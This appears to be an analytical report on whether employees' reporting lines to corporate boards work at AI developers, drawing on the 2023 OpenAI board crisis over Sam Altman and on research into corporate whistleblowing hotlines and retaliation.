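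Changes in the board's membership affected what employees were willing to tell it. Sutskever testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but had waited until most directors were not "obviously friendly" with Altman. That became the case after a series of directors left in 2023. For much of that year, Sutskever, who was a director and one of the best-informed people at OpenAI, had serious doubts about the chief executive but thought it pointless to raise them with the rest of the board. A hotline to the board would probably not have helped him, because he doubted that the other directors would act.

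### How the evidence reached the outside directors

In the autumn of 2023, Sutskever began talking to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley without Altman or Brockman. At their request, he collected screenshots and put them in a 52-page memo. He opened it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

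Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She and Sutskever were senior executives, so the information bypassed the chief executive but did not come from ordinary employees. This resembled what Fama and Jensen had expected of boards, where top managers would report on one another. It needed no formal procedure because Sutskever already sat on the board and Murati already knew him.

Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email. He testified that he kept it from Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions with the outside directors] disappear". He also worried about leaks in general. His fear of Altman's reaction may well have been justified, since Altman had brought up removing D'Angelo only months before.

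A serious drawback of the secrecy was that it discouraged checking. The memo accused Altman of misreporting the opinion of Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. Kwon could have settled the matter in a short conversation, but Sutskever never asked him. Murati said that Altman had lost an earlier job for similar behavior, and attributed the claim to another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever didn't ask Lightcap either. When a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, Sutskever answered, "It didn't occur to me."

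The memo suggested that directors talk to several employees. Sutskever did not know whether they had, and could not recall discussing it with them. The outside directors may have made inquiries that he never heard about. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a safety board review of GPT-4 Turbo, Sutskever said he had thought he knew at the time but realized in hindsight that he had not. He said that no new facts had changed his view, but that he had learned the importance of firsthand knowledge. He described secondhand knowledge as an invitation to investigate further. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

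Sutskever was also a party to some of the quarrels he described. One section of the memo concerned Altman telling him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. The directors therefore needed someone without a stake in those quarrels to interview the witnesses before they voted. Sutskever's involvement does not make the memo false, and an executive's colleagues are often the only people who can prove that the executive was dishonest.

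Toner relied on more than Sutskever and Murati. According to Fortune (2026), she testified that no single event had caused the dismissal and described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She, D'Angelo and McCauley had seen some of that behavior themselves. For example, Altman allegedly told others that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board, and McCauley knew whether she had said it. They seem to have concluded from the memo that executives who saw Altman every day had the same trouble with him.

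### The dismissal and its reversal

The three outside directors and Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, and OpenAI announced the dismissal on November 17, 2023. The four directors also removed Brockman from the board and made Murati interim chief executive. The public statement gave one reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and offered no examples.

Toner later said that the directors had kept their plans from almost everyone except their lawyers because they expected Altman to fight back. As a result, they had not prepared employees or Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Murati had provided much of the evidence, but she too pressed the directors for a fuller justification. McCauley testified that the directors soon heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and describing "an evil coup".

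Sutskever recalled a call that weekend in which the directors and Anthropic's leaders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, discussed merging the companies and letting Anthropic's leadership take over. He was very unhappy with the idea, while the other directors were much more open to it. The talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that destroying it would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Her reply is defensible as a point about a nonprofit's duties, because a charity exists to serve its purpose and might do so by closing a dangerous business. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but thought the answer that weekend was "definitely 'No'". Toner's reply must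 have sounded to employees who had heard no evidence of danger as though the board didn't care whether they had jobs.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, publicly offered to hire Altman and any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow him, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*. More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft. That number comes from *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, a summary of Hayden Field's report for The Verge. Taylor later said that over 95% of employees wanted Altman back.

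Sutskever signed too, and testified that he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. He had expected employees not to feel strongly about the dismissal either way, which shows how little even a founder and senior executive knew about how staff would react. Altman returned within days, and of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

### What the staff letter shows

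Employees had a great deal of money at stake. While Microsoft was discussing hiring the staff, Lightcap estimated that paying them for their OpenAI stock would cost about $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares, according to a text exchange that Heath found in the evidence. The lower figure averages about $33 million each for 750 people. The actual shares were surely very unequal, but even a small one could be worth more than the employee's house. If OpenAI collapsed, employees could lose most of this money unless Microsoft compensated them.

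Some people signed for other reasons. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She thought Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart, according to a report that Sarkari Forms reposted. Campbell was also critical of the company. She was one of 12 former employees who asked in 2025 to file a brief in Musk's case, Fortune (2025) reported. She also told the jury that the directors who arrived after the crisis lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

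Some employees may also have signed out of fear. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He refused to sign and later said that there was pressure to do so. He agreed that the board should resign, but objected that the letter did not call for an independent board to replace it. Everyone could see who had signed, and by the time most people were deciding, Altman looked likely to return. A secret ballot would have been much better evidence of what employees thought.

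Hardly any of the signers had seen the memo, so the letter does not show that the staff had weighed the accusations against Altman and rejected them. They had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors who would not explain themselves and whom most of them had probably never met. They also had a job offer from Microsoft in case Altman lost. Many people would make the same choice even if they knew the chief executive was dishonest.

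The letter shows that employees acting together can overrule an AI developer's board, even though they have no legal right to. They have this power because a developer's value depends heavily on a few hundred people whom competitors would hire the next day. It could help a board. If a chief executive launched a dangerous model against the directors' orders, a threat by 750 employees to leave would probably stop the launch faster than any court. In 2023, employees' threat to leave protected the chief executive instead. Employees who own stock and are personally loyal to the founder may often side with the chief executive, unless they know what the directors know.

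An employee can report an executive's behavior to the board and reasonably want it corrected without wanting the executive dismissed. Murati told directors about problems but was at best ambivalent about what they did in response. She had feared that OpenAI could collapse, and said that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive. Directors who treat every complaint as a request for dismissal will be surprised when the employees who complained oppose them.

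### The case against the old board

Murati described most of her criticism of Altman as "management related", according to Mint. She wanted him to lead clearly and stop undermining her. By her account he was also sometimes deceptive, which is more serious than an awkward management style, but she had worked closely with him and still preferred to keep him. The directors had seen less of his work and had more reason to be angry about being misled.

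Altman testified that the events of November 2023 were an "incredible betrayal." Musk's lawyer pressed him on the directors' claims that he was dishonest and had created a toxic culture of lying. Altman mostly asked the lawyer to direct him to specific testimony or said he was unaware of the accusations, according to Gold and Delouya in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*. These cautious answers to a hostile lawyer did little to settle what he had told the board about safety reviews.

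WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI's new board hired after Altman's return, conducted the main outside inquiry. Taylor and Summers oversaw it as a special committee. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including Toner and McCauley, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the old board's decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or about the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. According to OpenAI's own summary in March 2024, the firm found that trust between Altman and the directors had broken down, and that the directors had acted within their discretion in dismissing him, although his conduct had not required it.

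This conclusion seems to contradict McCauley, who agreed under oath that all three safety board incidents had contributed to the decision, but both accounts can be true. The directors dismissed Altman because they thought he had given them false information, some of it about safety reviews, not because they thought a particular model was dangerous. Toner has denied that a technical advance frightened them. The term "product safety" can exclude concerns about false information, although directors cannot oversee product safety if they cannot find out whether a review took place.

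OpenAI did not publish WilmerHale's full findings, so outsiders cannot check how the firm dealt with each incident. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial about Altman. She recalled that when D'Angelo interviewed Taylor as a possible director before the crisis, Taylor had mentioned knowing Altman for a long time. But Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

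In May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves. They wrote that if any company could have done so, it would have been OpenAI, with its nonprofit board and its mission to benefit humanity. Their experience had convinced them that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept the two women's account. They relied on WilmerHale's review and on their own six months of almost daily contact with the company, during which they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" on all relevant issues. Their experience is useful evidence of how he treated the new board in early 2024, when he had good reason to be careful, but it is weak evidence of what he told the old board in 2022.

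A better objection to Toner and McCauley is that their own mistakes could explain much of what happened. A more experienced board might have investigated first, prepared Microsoft and given the staff its reasons, and then kept Altman out despite the money at stake. But profit made their mistakes much more damaging. The employees' stock gave them a reason to oppose the board, and Microsoft could afford to offer them all jobs. Toner and McCauley have good grounds for saying that a company's internal rules are an unreliable protection for the public, although one failed attempt in 2023 does not prove that such rules always fail.

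### A verdict about timing

The jury ruled against Musk in May 2026 after deliberating for less than two hours. It found that he had sued too late, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

OpenAI won the case, but the court did not decide whether the company had betrayed its nonprofit mission, whether Altman had misled the directors, or whether they were right to dismiss him. Even a ruling for Musk might have left the last two questions open, because his claims were about OpenAI's obligations as a charity. The testimony about the board was relevant mostly to whether jurors should believe Altman.

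### A security memo to the directors

Aschenbrenner's case was closer to an ordinary employee's use of a direct line. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* summarizes the account he gave on a podcast in June 2024. Aschenbrenner wrote a memo warning that OpenAI's defenses against spies, especially from China, were too weak to protect its model weights and research secrets. After what he described as a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board.

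By his account, OpenAI's human resources department gave him an official warning for doing this and called his worries about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. The company later asked him about his views on safety, his team's loyalty and what he had done during the board crisis. He says that when OpenAI fired him in 2024, someone told him the security memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

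OpenAI's official reason for firing Aschenbrenner was a leak. He had shared a planning document with outside researchers about six months earlier. He says he had removed the confidential parts, and that the company objected to a line about preparing for advanced AI in 2027 or 2028, which his team had already discussed publicly. OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming during its investigation. A spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that OpenAI disagreed with how he described its security.

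The public evidence does not show which version is right. Aschenbrenner's account is detailed, but he is an interested party, and OpenAI has not published the records of its investigation. His most specific claim, that he was given a warning for writing to the board, is easy to check inside the company, because any such warning would be in his personnel file and any director could ask to see it. The directors had a strong reason to check, since a rule that punished employees for sending them security concerns would make almost every other direct line useless.

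The timing gave the company leverage over him because he was about to receive stock worth nearly $1 million. He says OpenAI offered it to him if he signed its exit documents. He refused to sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, also refused when he resigned in April 2024, although he understood that he could lose his vested stock. The papers he saw would have barred him from criticizing the company.

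Altman wrote in May 2024 that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested stock. He said he had not known about the threat to do so in its exit documents, and that he should have. If that is true, a chief executive, like a board, can be unaware of what happens lower in the company. Reporters at Vox exposed the practice, which no internal channel seems to have stopped before then.

### The right to warn

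On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about the risks of advanced AI. Eleven were from OpenAI. The four who still worked there all signed anonymously, which supported the letter's claim that employees feared retaliation. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

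The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, while no law yet covered many of the dangers of AI. They asked companies for four commitments:

- not to stop people from criticizing the company over risks, or punish them through their stock
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organization
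- to support open criticism that protects trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other procedures have failed

The last request was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, thought it would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they judged it right. He warned that this could be dangerous in itself and would damage the trust that let employees discuss AI risks in public. The letter did say that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process where one existed, but it did not say who would decide whether that process had failed. An employee whose complaint the board had carefully considered and rejected might think it had failed.

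OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate. It also pointed to its anonymous hotline and its new safety committee, the SSC, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. Both existed before the letter, so they did not result from it. In May, OpenAI had also begun releasing former employees from non-disparagement terms. By July 31, it had told a group of senators that it had voided those terms for all current and former staff and updated its documents.

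That largely met the signers' first request. On the second, the hotline let employees report anonymously but did not guarantee that their reports would reach a director. In August, Senator Warren's office asked Altman how many reports the hotline had received and how many had gone to the board. In October, OpenAI published a reporting policy, which it has since replaced. Public pressure probably hastened some of this, but the letter came amid news reports, resignations and a whistleblower complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

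### What a better-prepared board could have done

The directors' worst problem with information would have been easy to solve. All three incidents involving the Deployment Safety Board concerned whether a committee had approved something, which a director can verify. If the committee had sent its decisions to the outside directors whenever it sent them to management, the directors could have compared them with a list of launches and found any missing approvals without relying on Altman's word or a secret memo. Such records could not have shown whether Altman was setting executives against each other, which is a matter of judgment and required interviews with several people.

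The outside directors were independent enough to dismiss a powerful founder, which few boards would have tried, but they had little contact with the staff. Sutskever said he seldom dealt with Toner or McCauley in 2023 and saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met. If the directors had met regularly with safety researchers and engineers, more employees might have trusted them that November, and the directors might have learned in advance how employees would react to the dismissal. They could also have asked an outside lawyer to test Sutskever's evidence, so that their case did not rely so heavily on two executives in conflict with Altman.

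Besides keeping or firing Altman, the board could have required written proof of a safety review before any model was released, or put him on leave during an investigation. Either step would have warned him that the directors were suspicious, and he might have tried to remove them before they could fire him. But he would have had a harder time persuading 750 people to resign over missing proof of a safety review than over his own dismissal.

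OpenAI's directors now have this more limited kind of power, because the SSC can delay a single model without dismissing anyone. A dispute over who runs the company could still end as it did in 2023, because employees still own valuable stock and competitors are still eager to hire them. Directors who want to remove the chief executive would need to check their evidence and write down their reasons before employees start asking why.

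## What studies and disclosures show about whether these lines work

OpenAI's crisis is a single case, so it can't show how often employees' warnings reach directors or do any good. The best measurements come from other industries, where most reports concern harassment, theft, fraud and similar misconduct. AI developers have published very little about how people use their reporting channels.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

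Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies from 1996 to 2004. They searched roughly 800 news articles on each case to identify who first brought it to light. The figures here come from a 2009 draft and may differ from the published ones.

In about 30% of the cases, the company revealed the problem itself, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152 cases, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a stock falls, exposed 14.5%, and journalists and industry regulators 13% each. Outside auditors exposed only about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7%. Employees came across the evidence in their ordinary work, while most outsiders had to search for it.

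Financial rewards also made a large difference. Federal law pays people who report fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money recovered, and many such frauds occur in health care. Employees exposed 41% of health care frauds but only 14% of those in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for whistleblowers had an effect, although their data ended only two years after Congress passed it. Like Sarbanes-Oxley, California's SB 53 prohibits retaliation but pays no reward.

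The study's main weakness is that it includes only frauds that became public. If an employee warned the audit committee and the directors stopped the fraud that week, the case would not be in the sample. Dyck and colleagues also credited whoever started the public scandal. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower. The study is good evidence that employees know about wrongdoing, but it provides almost no evidence of how often telling a director works.

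Even when employees speak up, they may do so too late to affect an AI model's launch. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, cites figures from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners showing that frauds exposed by a tip had lasted a median of 17 months, compared with 24 months for those found by outside auditors and 36 for those found by law enforcement. If major AI models come out about every 110 days, a developer could release four more in 17 months.

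### Testing hotlines by using them

Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, tested the hotlines of nearly 250 US companies by sending each company four questions, about manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. At a fifth of the companies, he found at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone number, a link to the wrong web page or an email address that bounced. About 10% did not respond in time.

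*The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), an earlier draft of the study, describes the method in more detail. Soltes gave each company two weeks to answer. One took three weeks to reply to the question about bribery, and apologized that "something happened with the mailbox". Another company's phone line cut him off after 11 minutes. When he called again, it cut him off after 13, just as the person taking his report was finding him a PIN to follow it up.

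About 13% of the companies discouraged anonymous reporting. Companies that regulators had recently penalized or that showed signs of weak internal controls were somewhat more likely to discourage it, even though they had the most to learn from employees who were afraid to speak up.

Still, most companies answered promptly, and Soltes concluded in the draft that critics exaggerate when they claim companies routinely ignore their hotlines. But he asked for advice instead of accusing anyone, and he didn't answer the companies' follow-up questions, so he couldn't measure whether they would have investigated a real complaint properly. He also sampled large companies, which probably run better hotlines than small ones.

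A hotline that passes this kind of test can still fail if nobody investigates the reports properly. Soltes quotes a manager at ADT, a home security company, who wrote that its hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year but that nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. More than seven calls, going back two years, had pointed to one theft scheme. The company lost more than $100,000 to the scheme, and a proper response to the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

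Directors could run a better version of Soltes's test at their own company, because they could see whether a question reached a director, which Soltes could not. One of them could submit a question about a missing safety review through the hotline, without warning management, and see how long it took to reach the committee.

### Why more reports can be a good sign

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) studied nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies, using data from NAVEX Global, the largest hotline provider. Companies that received more reports went on to have fewer major lawsuits and government fines, and paid less when they had them. This is evidence against many executives' assumption that a company with few reports has few problems.

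Stubben and Welch's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an earlier version of their study, covering about 900 companies. They compared companies one standard deviation apart in how actively they used their hotlines, roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth. Over the next three years, the more active company had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Its employees were not noticeably more likely to complain to regulators.

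The likely explanation is that the number of reports depends on both how many problems a company has and how willing employees are to report them. Suppose two companies each have 40 problems. Employees at the first report half of them, so its directors hear about 20. Employees at the second report one in 20, so its directors hear about two. Judged by reports alone, the second company looks healthier, but its directors don't know about 38 of its problems.

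A count of zero reports is even less informative. If a company has ten serious problems a year and each has a 10% chance of being reported, it will receive no reports in about one year out of three. If each had a 50% chance, that would happen in about one year out of a thousand. Directors who see a zero should first ask whether employees know the hotline exists.

When 21st Century Fox, for example, was accused of ignoring misconduct by a television host, it answered that nobody had ever complained about him through its hotline. Several people familiar with the company told The New York Times that nobody there discussed having one. Fox replied that it had had a hotline for more than ten years but had only recently begun to "highlight" it. In an article about the research, NAVEX Global (2018) reported that many leadership teams had told compliance officers their goal was to receive zero reports.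 A company can reach that goal just by not telling employees about its hotline.

Directors can check what a low number of employee reports means by comparing it with what auditors find. If auditors find ten safety violations and employees had reported only one, employees are probably afraid to report or don't know where to do it. Boeing's directors, who learned that fewer people had used the company's safety channel in 2023, could have asked for that comparison.

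Stubben and Welch's result doesn't prove that reports prevent lawsuits. Companies that used their hotlines more were also older, more profitable and better governed, so good management could explain why they had both more reports and fewer lawsuits. All the companies were NAVEX customers, and NAVEX benefits if people believe that hotlines work. The researchers could not read what employees had written, and the study measured reports to management, not to directors.

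Reporting may even do harm if the company does little about the reports. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment on reporting systems in which punishment for misconduct is mild and hesitant, as it often is in real companies. Participants didn't risk their careers, so the experiment can't show how large the problem is at a real company. But it gives directors good reason to ask what happened to the people accused, as well as how many reports there were.

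### What the retaliation figures mean

Among the employees who exposed frauds in Dyck and colleagues' study, 45% did not identify themselves. Of those who did, 82% said that their company had fired them, pressed them to leave or significantly changed their duties. Many said they would not expose a fraud again.

Judging by the study's percentages, the 82% figure covers only about 15 named employees, each involved in a major public scandal. It counts their allegations rather than court findings. An engineer who quietly tells a compliance officer about a missing review probably faces a much lower risk. She may also face less visible retaliation, such as a dull assignment or a smaller bonus, which would not appear in a news article.

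AIWI, citing the SEC, says that people reported internally first in 75% of successful whistleblower cases in 2021. Soltes cites a similar figure, 83%, from a 2018 SEC report. Most people who go to the regulator have therefore probably given the company a chance already. The figures don't show that internal reports usually fail, because an employee whose company fixed the problem would have had little reason to contact the SEC.

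The second figure is that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented involved people who first reported internally. It doesn't measure how likely employees are to suffer retaliation if they report. Suppose 950 employees tell their company about a problem and another 50 go straight to the SEC. If 2% of each group suffers retaliation, there will be 19 cases from the first group and one from the second, so 95% of the victims will have reported internally. The share would also be 95% if the risk were 40% for both groups.

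The 95% figure can't show that internal reporting is riskier without data on how many people used each route. Internal reporting probably is riskier, because a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. If 75% of all whistleblowers had reported internally first, the 95% figure would mean that those who did faced about six times the risk of retaliation that the others faced. But the 75% describes only successful cases, so the two figures can't safely be combined this way. A sixfold difference also wouldn't establish how high either risk was, since it could mean 60% against 10%, or 0.6% against 0.1%.

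The SEC's figures also leave out many people. The Dodd-Frank Act doesn't protect an employee who reported a concern only to her manager, so if she then loses her job, she may never be counted.

To measure the risk of retaliation properly, a company would have to compare the pay, promotions and dismissals of everyone who reported a concern with those of similar colleagues who had not, over the year or two after each report. AI developers already have these data in their personnel records.

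### What AI developers have disclosed

No such comparison is public for any AI developer, and even simple counts are hard to find. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) looked for regular measurements of reports, outcomes, retaliation and employee satisfaction at nine AI companies, and all nine scored zero. Some large companies, including Volkswagen, Siemens and Microsoft (itself an AI developer), do publish yearly statistics on their reporting systems.

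Anthropic has disclosed a little more than most AI developers. According to AIWI, Anthropic informally gave METR information about the use of its reporting system during a review of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), but AIWI gives no numbers. In the first published version of its reporting procedure, Anthropic also committed to monitoring compliance with the procedure through internal and external reviews. AIWI hoped that this would lead Anthropic to publish figures regularly.

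In October 2024, Anthropic also admitted that it had fallen short of the letter of its RSP in four ways. In one case, it finished a round of tests three days late. In another, some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which could make the model seem less capable than it was. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk.

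The company found the lapses by reviewing its own compliance, and didn't say whether any employee had reported them earlier. If employees had reported the incomplete tests months before the review, either the channel worked and management was slow to act, or the reports got lost. If nobody had reported them, directors would know that they couldn't rely on employees to report this kind of lapse.

Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its safety framework. All reports would go to an internal governance group, the chief AI officer and the "Director of Alignment and Risk", who is an employee, not a board member. The description doesn't mention Meta's board, though SB 53 requires the company to share some of these reports with its directors.

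Public accusations of retaliation are a poor substitute for company data, because some may be wrong and many employees who suffer retaliation never speak publicly. The institute's list for OpenAI includes Ryan Beiermeister, an executive whom the company fired in January 2026 after she had opposed a planned feature for erotic conversations. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination. At Google, Victoria Woodall, a senior sales employee in Britain, claimed that the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager, but a judge dismissed all her claims.

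### What insiders say

Employees' opinions might show problems that companies don't disclose. AIWI interviewed current and former employees of leading AI companies and found that many did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. One person felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. Another expected that using it would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal.

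These interviews are believable but don't show how common such worries are. AIWI helps people who want to raise concerns, so it probably hears more from unhappy employees than contented ones. It has also designed an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and intends to publish a report. It planned to screen out impostors partly by asking about trivial details only insiders would know. Even so, the answers may not be representative, because people who distrust their employer may be more eager than others to respond, or may be too frightened to.

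A company could learn much more about whether these lines work by surveying all its staff through an outside firm. The Future of Life Institute's standard for good practice is that at least 70% of employees agree they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its evidence on the nine companies includes no survey showing whether any of them meets this standard. Directors would also need the results by team, because 90% agreement across a company could hide 30% agreement among the people who test its models.

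AIWI has also studied six cases in which the whistleblower's name is public. In all six, the person tried internal channels first and then went outside the company, and the company changed something afterwards. One of the whistleblowers, Shane Jones, warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexual pictures. Microsoft kept the product on sale but later updated some of its safety features.

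Six well-known cases can't show how often reporting works, because controversial cases are more likely to become known. The changes also came after each dispute had gone outside the company, so they are better evidence of the effect of publicity than of internal channels.

### How independent raters grade the companies

In the institute's index, independent experts grade each company on "governance and accountability" after looking at its legal structure, the openness and quality of its whistleblowing policy, and how it has treated people who raised concerns. The experts decide how much weight to give each factor.

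The institute's own staff rate the quality of the policy by scoring 29 items from 0 to 10. They took the items mainly from international standards and the European Union's Whistleblower Directive, and added some about AI safety.

| Developer | Governance grade | Policy quality, average | Separate channel for reports about executives | Acknowledges reports within seven days | Right to appeal | Measures how well the system works |
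|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 5.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | C | 5.4 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 5.6 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Meta | D+ | 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | F | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic has the highest average, but it received no marks on one of the measures that matter most to a board, having a separate route for complaints about senior executives. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received full marks on that measure. OpenAI told the institute that employees can report to a board member or a board committee, but its written policy doesn't make clear whether this applies to safety concerns.

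A full score doesn't guarantee that a report will reach the board, though, because OpenAI can choose whether to notify the audit committee. Anthropic's zero is also a little low, because the RSP requires a board member to be among the possible recipients of reports about its Responsible Scaling Officer.

The scores partly measure openness, because the institute gave zero points wherever it found no information. A company with an excellent private system could therefore score badly. The institute also relied on companies' answers about themselves. Google DeepMind's policy is not public, and xAI's score is based on the previous year's survey because the company didn't answer the latest one.

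A good policy may also have little effect in practice. Meta's average is not far below Anthropic's, but the index criticizes Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy who wrote a critical memoir. Employees who read Meta's policy have probably also read about her case, in which an arbitration ruling exposes her to $50,000 in penalties for each breach of the agreement.

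The grades use evidence up to June 3, 2026, so they don't reflect the Hugging Face attack in July or OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in the autumn. Some of the index's recommendations bear directly on the board's power. The index recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, and it found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

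### How far the older evidence applies to AI

The results from other industries should apply best to reports of broken rules. An investigator can determine from the records whether a safety review is missing, just as with a false entry in the accounts. But honest experts may disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release, and compliance staff might mark such a concern "unsubstantiated" when they only mean that someone senior disagreed. A company that judged its channel by the share of reports it confirmed would then undervalue some of the most important ones.

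Most of the reports that Stubben and Welch studied were also unlike those an AI safety researcher would write. About 55% concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 8% workplace safety and less than 1% accounting. Lawsuits are a reasonable measure of harm from harassment, but a poor one for a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. The sample averaged almost 2,000 reports per company, while an AI developer might receive only five serious safety reports in a year, so its directors would learn more from reading the reports than from counting them.

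Soltes's findings need less adjustment. A broken web form stops a report about a dangerous model just as it stops one about bribery.

Employees of AI companies are harder to compare with other workers because of their wealth. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that they could lose large future payouts. Suppose an engineer will receive $3 million in stock only if she stays. If she thinks reporting carries a 5% risk of dismissal, her expected loss is $150,000, and no law entitles her to payment for taking that risk.

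Many AI researchers could find another well-paid job within weeks, which few accountants at Enron could have expected. Those who have already sold some stock may be able to live without a salary for years. This should make them braver about raising concerns, but it also makes it easier to leave instead. An engineer who dislikes a launch can join a competitor without telling anyone why, and the directors lose a person who could have warned them. Exit interviews with an outside director would recover some of what she could have told them, at little risk to her once she has decided to leave.

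### What nobody has measured

None of these studies followed a warning from an employee to a director and then to a decision. Dyck and colleagues started with public scandals, Soltes's study ended with the company's reply, and Stubben and Welch looked at lawsuits years later. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee had delayed some models, which is evidence that directors changed decisions, but public accounts of his testimony don't connect any delay with an employee's report.

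An AI developer could easily measure whether its direct line to the board works. For each report of a broken safety rule, it would record when the employee filed it, when an independent director first read it, when the company released the model, and what the directors did. It could publish how many reports reached a director before the release and how many led to a delay, a new test or some other change. Outsiders would learn more from a count such as eight reports, six read before release and two releases delayed, than from any of the policies now public.

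Even those numbers would leave some doubt about whether a report caused a delay, since the directors might have delayed the release anyway. The directors could reduce that doubt by recording which way they were leaning before they read the report. If employees make only a few reports a year, publishing details could expose the people who made them. In that case, the company could show the full record to an outside reviewer and publish only the totals. The reviewer would also need to speak to employees, because the directors' records may not include reports that never reached them.
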